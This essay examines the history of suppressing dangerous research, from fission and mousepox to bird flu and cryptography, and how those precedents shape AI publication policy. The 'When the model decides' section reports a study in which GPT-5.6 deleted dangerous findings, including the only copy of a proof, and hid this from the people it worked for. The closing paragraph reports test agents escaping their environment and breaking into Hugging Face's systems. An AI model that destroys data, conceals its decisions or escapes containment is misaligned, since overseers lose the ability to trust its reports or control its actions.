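Scientists who favoured publication argued that defenders needed the results. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, had led a 1997 study for the government on the threat of engineered microbes, and critics had dismissed it as futuristic. He told Cohen that he was "enormously relieved" by the mousepox result, because people needed at least one real example before they would act. Block had an interest in seeing his work vindicated, but he was right that officials rarely prepare for a threat nobody has shown to be possible.

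His argument supports announcing the finding more than printing the method. An official deciding whether to stockpile a second kind of smallpox drug needs to know only that a virus might defeat the vaccine, but the scientist developing that drug probably needs the details. Journals found it hard to give the methods only to the scientists who needed them, because anyone could read a published paper and leaving the methods out would make it much less useful to science.

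Defenders of publication also pointed to what was already in print. In *Killer virus*, Henderson told *New Scientist* that what amounted to blueprints for making microbes more harmful regularly appeared in open journals, and admitted he had no idea what to do about it. If that is so, suppressing one more paper achieves little, though the literature as a whole may still be harmful.

A stronger argument is that a written method leaves out much of what an experienced scientist knows, such as which steps tend to fail and what a failure looks like. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, even a reader with the published methods for altering influenza would need further knowledge and skill to repeat the work. Kathleen Vogel, who studies the sociology of weapons, found that the polio synthesis had depended on a delicate preparation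 that even trained people had trouble making. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and science graduates, but its attempts to attack people with biological agents failed. Its attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed thirteen people, used a chemical agent.

But a skilled researcher who wanted to cause harm would need only an idea from a published paper. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although he died before any trial.

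Synthesising viruses has also become easier. Wimmer's team took about three years to make poliovirus, while in 2003 Venter's team took two weeks to assemble a somewhat smaller virus that infects bacteria. Michigan Public (2018) reported on David Evans, a Canadian scientist who had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the hope of making a better vaccine. His critics complained that he had in effect published the recipe for smallpox.

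Ray Kidder could argue that scarce material would still be an obstacle to making nuclear weapons after the idea became public. That argument is weaker in biology because microbes reproduce. The main remaining obstacle is skill, and every improvement in laboratory equipment that helps honest researchers also reduces the skill anyone needs.

Those who wanted more restraint argued that a contagious microbe could spread far beyond the place where someone released it, so even a very unlikely misuse might kill more people than the research saved. This argument resembles Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" and has the same gap, since suppressing a paper that would have helped to prevent a natural pandemic could also lead to millions of deaths. Nobody knew how likely either disaster was, and the Congressional Research Service found no accepted way of working it out. Estimates of the chance of a serious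 laboratory accident, which should be easier to make, ranged from likely in the near future to almost zero.

The complaint that scientists were judging their own work is harder to answer. Some researchers thought existing checks were enough. Alistair Ramsay, for instance, said in Physiology News that peer review already weeds out most dangerous proposals for publicly funded research. Yet the mousepox experiment had passed two committees, and when Ramshaw sought outside advice about publishing it, one of the experts he consulted, Fenner, was from his own institute. Scientific careers depend on publication, so a researcher with a surprising result has a strong incentive to think it safe to publish. This does not show that Jackson and Ramshaw were wrong, but people with nothing to gain from the paper should have had some part in the decision.

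### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 the board faced two papers of the kind it had been set up for. H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the US government, separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

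The modified viruses were less frightening than the first news reports implied. Kawaoka's did not kill the ferrets, and Fouchier's spread less easily than seasonal flu and caused milder disease when it passed through the air. But no one knew how either virus would behave in people.

On 20 December 2011 the board announced its advice that both journals leave out key details. This was the first time it had recommended withholding anything. According to Michael Tu of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Fouchier and Kawaoka accepted the advice at first, and in January they and other leading flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted about a year.

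The board wanted the missing details to go to scientists with a legitimate need for them, but nobody had a system for deciding who those scientists were. The editors of both journals said they did not know how to do it. Hundreds of people would have qualified, and Tu asks whether such a system would have kept the latest anthrax research from Ivins. Directive 189 offered no option between classifying research and leaving it unrestricted, and officials could hardly classify work that many colleagues already knew about, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September. Richard Ebright, a biologist who wanted to stop such research altogether, called controls on publication "utterly futile".

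In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full. Supporters argued that health officials could watch for the same changes in wild viruses, where some had already appeared. Other experts doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the information. Henderson, who had seen no reason to suppress the mousepox paper, was more cautious this time. In a January broadcast carried by Arizona Public Radio (2012), he cited smallpox as a precedent. Only two laboratories may hold that virus, and an international group must approve each experiment on it.

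The American government asked the board to reconsider the papers after they were revised. On 30 March the board unanimously approved Kawaoka's and voted twelve to six to approve Fouchier's. One member alleged that the NIH had chosen speakers who favoured publication. The complaint was serious even if the speakers were right, because the NIH had funded the research and ran the board.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish and could face up to six years in prison if he published without one. He said he would ignore the requirement, then applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but in 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds without deciding whether the government could require a licence to publish a scientific paper. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science*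 published Fouchier's in June.

The two papers were published several months late, with their scientific details intact and extra discussion of benefits and safety. The board had taken the strongest step available to it, but found that nobody could carry it out. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), former board members Imperiale and Casadevall concluded that this category had not clearly identified the research that needed scrutiny.

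### From journals to grants

The government then turned to earlier stages of research, as the Fink committee had advised. In 2012 it began to screen federally funded projects on fifteen microbes and toxins. In 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, it paused funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 with a new review process. By then, according to Imperiale and Casadevall, people outside the security agencies feared an accidental release more than a deliberate attack.

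Grant rules apply only to scientists who take the grants, and Evans had private funding for his horsepox work. Even funded scientists could be unsure what they had to report. When Boston University researchers tested a modified Covid virus in 2022, an NIH official said they should have discussed it with the agency first. But Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the federal guidance was vague about experiments that scientists think of after a grant has begun.

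In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that covered many more microbes and was to take effect a year later. It required researchers to assess their own projects first, and institutions and funding agencies to review the risky ones. Research now counted as of concern if someone could misuse its results "with no, or only minor, modification", as quoted in Biosafety Now's *Virus Research of Concern*. The policy kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated" but explained it as an outcome that relevant experts would expect with more than a trivial likelihood. This explanation helps a little, but experts who disagree about the likelihood will still disagree about whether the research belongs in the category.

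On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain experiments that make a microbe more harmful, until the new rules were ready. It ended federal funding for this research altogether in countries such as China and Iran. It also called for a plan for privately funded work. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

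Stopping an experiment avoids the problem of hiding its result, but then nobody learns the result. In Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025), Casadevall imagines a virus that has just jumped to a new species. To find out whether it could spread further, scientists might have to test whether it can adapt to the cells of other animals, which would be an experiment of concern. He said he was not recommending the test. An official who refuses to fund it has to judge its value without knowing the result, whereas the editors of 2012 had seen the results they were judging.

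## How these cases entered writing and policy on AI

By the time the bird flu papers came out in 2012, people who worried about advanced AI were already recounting the story of Szilard and Fermi. AI companies later began to withhold some of their own work, but they did not necessarily get the idea from the physicists. When they named a precedent for their secrecy, it was usually something other than the atomic bomb.

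### What Bostrom passed on

Bostrom's typology gave AI writers terms for information hazards but little of the history of secrecy. Bostrom illustrates data, idea and attention hazards with atomic bombs and germs, but where he defines them he cites nothing on Szilard's pact, the *Progressive* case or the mousepox paper. The only suppression attempt he cites there is the British ban on *Spycatcher*. A reader of those pages would learn that clumsy suppression often backfires, but not how more careful attempts had turned out.

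Bostrom warns that a technological lead tends to leak away, but he also gives reasons for a leading country to slow its own military research. If a kind of weapon eventually becomes so good that nobody can improve it much, the leader loses its advantage once every country reaches that level. Bostrom thinks the hydrogen bomb may have nearly reached this point for deterrence. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should therefore advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. He also suggests that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it depends on electronics more than its enemies do. These are reasons for not making a discovery at all, whereas Szilard and the journal editors were mostly trying to hide discoveries already made.

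Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017). He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good. He worried more about sharing code and scientific results, because it could bring competitors so close together that any of them that slowed down for safety would fall behind.

The typology includes an "artificial intelligence hazard", but this category has little to do with publication. Bostrom uses the term for risks that come mainly from a program's intelligence rather than from the machinery it first controls. He lists it among the dangers of information systems, along with the failure and misuse of computer networks. A paper explaining how to build such a program would fall under his data or idea hazards, as would a paper on bombs.

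AI writers also had their own example of clumsy suppression. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, had started a discussion site called LessWrong. In July 2010 he deleted a post from the site and banned discussion of its subject. The post speculated that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it but had not helped to build it. The ban probably made this idea, known as Roko's basilisk, much more famous than the post alone would have. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had not thought the argument correct. If he was right, the idea was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because the term covers only true information, which also rules out Boyle's mercury.

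### Szilard and Fermi in writing on AI

Yudkowsky has returned to the story of Szilard and Fermi for years, often to make points unrelated to secrecy. In a 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited, he compared an AI that improves itself to Fermi's first reactor. Each fission in the reactor caused an average of 1.0006 more, so the reaction grew. If the average had been slightly below 1, it would have died out. In his 2017 essay on forecasting, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", he writes that Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Fermi gave Rabi the same estimate as a 10 per cent chance of success, but Yudkowsky's wording makes it sound like a blunder.

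Eliezer Yudkowsky used the secrecy about fission research in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Its hero recalls that Fermi accepted a majority vote against publishing the discovery that graphite could serve as a moderator. In the hero's account, the Germans therefore knew only about heavy water and depended on a single plant in Norway. The novel combines two episodes. The vote in 1939 concerned the papers on neutrons, and Fermi withheld the graphite measurement a year later. The real events were less tidy than Yudkowsky's version, which makes a better story because a few friends who are willing to be outvoted keep the bomb from Hitler.

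Richard Rhodes's popular history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) probably did more than any other book to spread the claim that secrecy began just in time to stop German researchers from pursuing graphite, a cheap and effective moderator. Long extracts from the book circulated in online discussions of AI risk in 2013. They also included some of the case against secrecy, such as Bohr's insistence that physicists must never adopt it and Soviet physicists' observation that famous names had vanished from the journals.

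MIRI then paid for Katja Grace to check the story. She interviewed Rhodes and Alex Wellerstein for her study of more than seventy pages, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). MIRI wanted to know whether Szilard really had foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk, and whether people worried about AI could learn from him.

Grace found Szilard's predictions impressive but his achievements more doubtful. She could not tell whether he had taken out his secret patent to hide the chain reaction or to alert the armed forces to it, and it did neither. His later requests to colleagues worked better, keeping many sensitive results out of print and encouraging other physicists to ask for secrecy too. She concluded that Szilard's efforts had probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone. They may have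 made little actual difference, because the German project fell far behind for other reasons.

The German documents that Park, Herzele and Koeth published in 2024 suggest that even this account was slightly generous, at least about graphite. But Grace had already given people in AI safety good reason to doubt the heroic version of the story. She was also sceptical about Szilard's most famous success, the letter from Einstein that alerted Roosevelt. The letter led to a government committee on uranium, but she found no sign that the committee caused the American project to speed up later.

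Some readers have since applied the new vocabulary to older cases. People discussing AI safety now quote Judge Warren's 1979 ruling as a decision about a nuclear "infohazard", a word nobody used at the time. They quote the passage on the "disparity of risk", which is the most striking part of the ruling and also the weakest. Nuclear comparisons of all kinds had become so common by September 2026 that Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, blamed them for misdirecting AI policy.

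### The publication policies of 2018 and 2019

OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish, but they were having doubts within weeks. Elon Musk, one of the founders, circulated Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?", which compared open AI development to spreading nuclear weapons. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, replied in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building advanced AI, and that not sharing the science was "totally OK". OpenAI released these emails in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk. The emails are the clearest evidence that a nuclear analogy influenced an AI company's thinking about publication, though Sutskever's reply discussed unsafe AI and did not mention bombs.

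OpenAI made the change of mind public in its Charter of April 2018. It was still publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter names no precedent and did not itself withhold any research. It also gives no test for deciding when a result is too dangerous to publish, so outsiders could not predict what OpenAI would withhold or check afterwards whether it had followed its own rule.

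In February 2018, researchers from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, OpenAI and several other organisations published a report called *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It advised AI researchers to learn from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, especially computer security. It also suggested assessing the risk of some papers before publication and sharing some results only with selected people. The report documents that these ideas came mainly from the practices of people who find flaws in software.

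MIRI went much further in November 2018, when its director, Nate Soares, announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed by default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication was expected to have a particular safety benefit. This reversed the usual burden of proof, much as the Atomic Energy Act had, but the policy was voluntary and applied to only a handful of people.

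Soares worried that some of the institute's ideas might help others build powerful AI sooner. But he also wanted his researchers to think without stopping at each step to ask whether an idea was safe to publish or how it would look to outsiders. As a historical precedent for this, he cited the isolated scientists who had often done the early work in a field. He thought isolation had perhaps helped them develop a new way of seeing a problem before they had to explain it in other people's terms, an argument Merton would have regarded as a defence of Cavendish.

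In December 2020 the institute reported that this research had largely failed and began looking for other approaches. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the institute ever had a dangerous result to hide, or whether secrecy contributed to the failure by keeping away critics who might have spotted a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares later turned to public argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argued that publishing research into more powerful AI methods should be illegal. This was similar to the change physicists had gone through in about six years, from voluntary withholding to control by statute.

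OpenAI's decision about GPT-2, a program that writes text, attracted far more attention. In February 2019 the company described the program and published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training code and data. OpenAI feared that people would use the program to produce fake news, spam and abuse in large quantities. It called the decision an experiment and cited the debates over responsible publication in biotechnology and computer security as precedents.

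In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI withheld the data but published the idea, because its paper explained how the program worked. Other researchers needed only computers and time to build their own. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, was one of the people who tried. He announced in June that he would publish a copy of the full model, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, because he did not want to undermine the first attempt by a large laboratory to be careful. Louis Turner had made a similar choice in 1940, when Szilard asked him to hold back his paper. But on 22 August, six months after OpenAI withheld the model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, released their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that the computing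 had cost about $50,000.

OpenAI meanwhile released one of its own models in May, a larger one in August and the full version on 5 November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the full version an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time.

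The fears expressed in February therefore look exaggerated. The lack of misuse is not evidence that withholding the model worked, because anyone could have used the Brown copy from August onward. The delay did allow time for the survey and the detector, so it achieved more than the delay to Wein and Liu's milk paper. Critics complained that OpenAI had stirred up publicity by calling its product dangerous. The publicity was considerable, but the company could hardly have started a public debate about publication without it.

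OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 without a staged release. It gave no details of the model's size, its training data or the computers used to train it, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Sutskever told a reporter that the company's earlier openness had been wrong. Because a firm would withhold the same details to protect a trade secret as to keep dangerous information from spreading, outsiders could not separate OpenAI's two reasons.

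### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December 2026, they appealed to cryptography's traditions, writing in a joint statement that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They did not mention the physicists, the biologists or the NSA's dispute with Hellman, but the arrangements are similar enough to compare in detail.

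| | Breit's committee, 1940 | Cryptography review, 1980s | Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the danger | Breit and fellow physicists | The NSA, with an appeal committee | A federal advisory board | Two companies, in consultation with the government |
| What they wanted withheld | Whole papers | Whatever the NSA asked authors to change or delay | Key details | Methods, names of algorithms and dates of discovery |
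| Who would still see it | Physicists advising the committee | Journals, referees and colleagues | Scientists with a legitimate need, whom nobody could select | The government, with some outsiders briefed on the problem |
| How it ended | Journals printed the papers later, with their original dates | It faded as the field grew | Journals published both papers in full | No date announced |

Breit's physicists had a clearer promise of eventual publication and credit than anyone had in 2026. The AI companies need such a promise less, because their reward comes from customers and investors, and they already got much of the credit by announcing that they had found the weaknesses.

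Szilard had struggled to interest officials in uranium, whereas the officials the AI companies approached were immediately alarmed. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies told the NSA and a federal office for AI standards that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations had been going on since the summer, and the secret held for months.

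Caputo and colleagues describe rumours in late November that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a problem about which calculations computers can do quickly, with large implications for encryption. On 2 December the NSA called for faster upgrades because of what the companies had told it, while a separate government statement the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged and security companies' shares soared. The joint statement three days later was partly meant to calm people, and one official added that nobody needed to hoard food.

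Anthropic handled another discovery differently during the same weeks. It had found a new attack on the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, to which everyone was supposed to be moving. It shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. CIRG, a group of specialists who review such incidents, explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that users should not panic, because the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using the highest security level that each application can support, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

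Outsiders could not give such precise advice about the December weaknesses, and the public had to take the companies' and governments' word that there was no immediate danger. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they have a solution without revealing it, may be a partial remedy, though the joint statement did not include one. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes this use of the technique, but also reports that Google's attempt to keep a quantum computing result secret for safety reasons backfired.

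### A request to stop looking

The government reportedly asked companies to pause research as well as keep quiet. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, according to one of them, and Google had stopped most such work in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

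Breit's committee and the cryptography review both left scientists free to make discoveries. The pause is closer to the flu researchers' voluntary halt of 2012, or to Bostrom's advice that whoever is ahead should sometimes avoid inventing what their enemies could copy. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and a pause would keep the companies from producing more results that could be stolen. There is no sign that the officials got the idea from Bostrom.

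The companies evidently had reservations. Their joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI's own research was at a standstill at the time. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and thought careful disclosure essential when defenders need time, but she firmly distinguished caution in announcing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She has a stake in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though cryptographers have made the same argument since the 1970s.

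One of those sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would use up almost two thirds of the American lead if Chinese researchers kept working at the same speed. The calculation assumes that a general lead in AI is also a lead in codebreaking, which nobody outside the laboratories can check. The calculation would also matter less if the Chinese advance depended on stolen American results.

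Geo News also reports that the NSA was considering permanent rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would get a first look at any significant finding. The NSA had shown the proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or who would enforce them. The story compares them with the export controls of the 1990s, which eventually failed, but they are closer to the voluntary review of the 1980s. Academics had tolerated that scheme because they could submit a paper to the agency and for publication at the same time, which a first look would no longer allow. Clearances would also exclude many foreign researchers, some of whom, one source said, might lose access to their own work. Americans who invented an atomic device without holding a clearance had faced the same problem since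 1946.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case in which the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research, and told Reuters that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. Hellman had said much the same about a proposed law in the 1970s. VandeHei, by contrast, approves of the NSA's involvement, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime, and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models. Outsiders cannot count these decisions, just as they cannot count the research grants that Inman tried to influence.

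The companies also said they were strengthening safeguards on both commercial and internal models so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A journal's job is done once it withholds a paper, but withholding a finding is not enough for these companies, because a model that has found one weakness may find it again for the next person who asks.

### When the model decides

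Some researchers have begun to ask whether an AI model would keep a dangerous discovery from its own users. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, had four models play an independent research agent that had just verified a major result, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. They used eight results each from mathematics, biology and physics, and five of the eight in each field could be misused. The model had to send a report to an organisation and learned that the organisation's reports often leaked to the military. The researchers never told it that any result was dangerous.

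GPT-5.6 left the dangerous result out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of the trials, it deleted the result and did not report it. The other three models, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted anything and always disclosed it when they did.

The researchers introduce the experiment with Szilard, who they say filed his secret patent to stop knowledge of the chain reaction from spreading, though Grace had found his purpose unclear. The researchers' scenario also makes secrecy look more useful than it was for Szilard, because they told each model that no human could make the discovery in a lifetime, whereas several laboratories were about to make the same discovery as Szilard. The models may also have identified the scenario as a test, so their behaviour is uncertain evidence of what they would do in a real laboratory.

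Still, a model that behaved this way in a real case would be deciding as Tartaglia did, with nobody to consult. When Tartaglia changed his mind about gunnery, he still remembered some of what he had burned. In one of the mathematical trials, GPT-5.6 deleted the only copy of the proof and reported only the ordinary findings, so the people it worked for would not have known there was a decision to reverse.

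## The inherited assumptions tested against AI

Szilard, Judge Warren and the biology editors disagreed about a good deal, but they shared some assumptions that people who withhold AI research now rely on. Any of these assumptions could be false, and whether one is false for AI often depends on what a company is withholding: an idea, a training method, the model itself or the right to use it.

### Cutting out the dangerous part

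In 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a paper on botulinum toxin without the genetic sequence. Its editors assumed they could separate the dangerous content from the rest. An AI company has at least four candidates for the dangerous content. One is the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

| What the company withholds | What an outsider who got it would still need | Whether the company could take it back |
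|---|---|---|
| A general idea | Time to work out the details, then computers, data and engineers | No |
| A detailed training method | Computers, data and engineers | No |
| A model's weights | Computers to run the model | No |
| Access to a running model | An account | Yes, except for answers already given |

Weights are the easiest of these to guard, since a company can keep them on a few secured servers. Methods are much harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that a training method may exist in code, documents and several people's heads at once. It identifies 44 ways outsiders could get hold of one, and finds no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism behind today's language models is so compact that someone could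 give it away in an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers and staff to build them.

Keeping a model's weights secret works well to contain its dangerous skills, but trying to separate those skills from useful ones within the weights does not. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model also became far better at exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build working attacks, rose from its predecessor's 24.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent, more than its designers had intended. Z.ai could not remove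 this skill the way an editor removes a sequence, because the same training had produced the skill that defenders wanted.

Access is the easiest to divide, because a company that runs its own model can refuse particular requests, watch for misuse and ban users while everyone else keeps using it. The editors' assumption therefore holds best for access. It holds for weights only if the company withholds all of them, and it fails for most ideas.

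### Getting everyone to hold back

Breit's committee succeeded in 1940 because a few journal editors controlled nearly everything that American physicists published. Anyone who relies on voluntary withholding assumes, as Breit did, that few people hold a dangerous finding and that somebody can reach them.

This is roughly true of the most advanced AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have built every leading model since 2023. When progress on encryption alarmed the NSA in 2026, the agency had only a few companies to talk to.

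The developers close behind are harder to reach. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months, and by seven on average. Several Chinese companies and some American ones release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. It takes only one company to release a model, so the unilateralist's curse applies to these companies as it did to the fission laboratories.

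Companies outside the American government's control may still take the danger seriously. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested the model, voluntarily doing for a short time what American companies were doing. Once it released the weights, everybody who downloaded them had a copy, and no later agreement among companies could have got them back. Few people hold a new advance for the first several months, and a pact that needs longer than that will probably fail.

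### What a few months buy

Warren thought that delaying other countries' hydrogen bombs was worthwhile even if they would eventually build them. Whether delay is worthwhile in AI depends first on how long it lasts. Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and that lag is a reasonable guide to how fast others match what a company keeps secret.

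Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap since January at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, while Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

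Open models lag somewhat further behind the frontier in hacking, the most obviously dangerous skill, than they do on average. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models in 2026 and put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, tested the newer GLM-5.3 and found a gap of six to seven months.

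In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Less than five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert overrates GLM-5.3 when he considers it a match for Mythos Preview. On Z.ai's own tests, it was slightly better at finding flaws than Claude Mythos 5, a later Mythos model, but it scored 54.4 per cent against 78.0 on building attacks. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch by Lee and Barry's figure also puts it level with the best closed models of about January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

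Closed rivals can catch up more quickly. AISI gave Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ten attempts each at breaking into a simulated company network. Mythos succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times, but ten attempts are too few to make much of the difference. Mythos probably did have a lead, because it was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI was still close behind within weeks.

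These gaps measure the time between public releases. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company keeps a model private for three months and others match it four months after its release, they have taken seven months to catch up, and secrecy may have lengthened that time.

One way to catch up is *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Google has complained about it, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts for this purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think distillation partly explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek could compete in 2025 with much less computing power. DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out its earlier research. Selling access to a model therefore gives others some help in copying it,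 even if the company never publishes its methods.

Others doubt that the methods are very secret. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies do not have much "secret sauce", since open models are close behind despite having less computing power and worse data. Distillation could also explain why they are close, because a follower can copy what a model does without learning how its makers trained it. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, adds that some methods bring larger gains to whoever has more computing power. A follower who learned such a method would benefit less than the leader.

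The cost of using a capability also falls, so an attacker who can't afford it at first may be able to months later. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, about one forty-fifth as much.

A delay of four to seven months greatly helps a defender who can finish repairs in one month, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its systems would still be exposed for another 17 to 20 months. The benefit of delay therefore outweighs its drawbacks when somebody is using the time and can finish soon. That was true of a browser maker in 2026, but it is unlikely to be true of a whole society adjusting to AI.

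### Which mistake is worse

In his "disparity of risk" argument, Judge Warren assumed that wrongly releasing information does more harm than wrongly withholding it, because only withholding can be reversed. His point about reversibility holds for model weights. AISI points out that after a release, anyone can remove a model's safeguards and run unmonitored copies, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. A company that delays release by a month can still publish the weights. This is a sound reason to test before release, as Z.ai did.

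Forecasts of how much harm the spread of AI capabilities would cause got an unusually direct test in 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that the fallout "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. After GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, Lambert wrote that little had changed and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

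"Black October" followed, a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026) still largely defended his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment. He deserves some credit for saying so within weeks. The episode counts against the predictions of immediate catastrophe, but a few months without one cannot show that the next model will be as manageable.

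Withholding model weights also does harm. In summer 2026 OpenAI's test agents escaped from their environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. AISI, which worries about open weights, also says some kinds of safety research require them.

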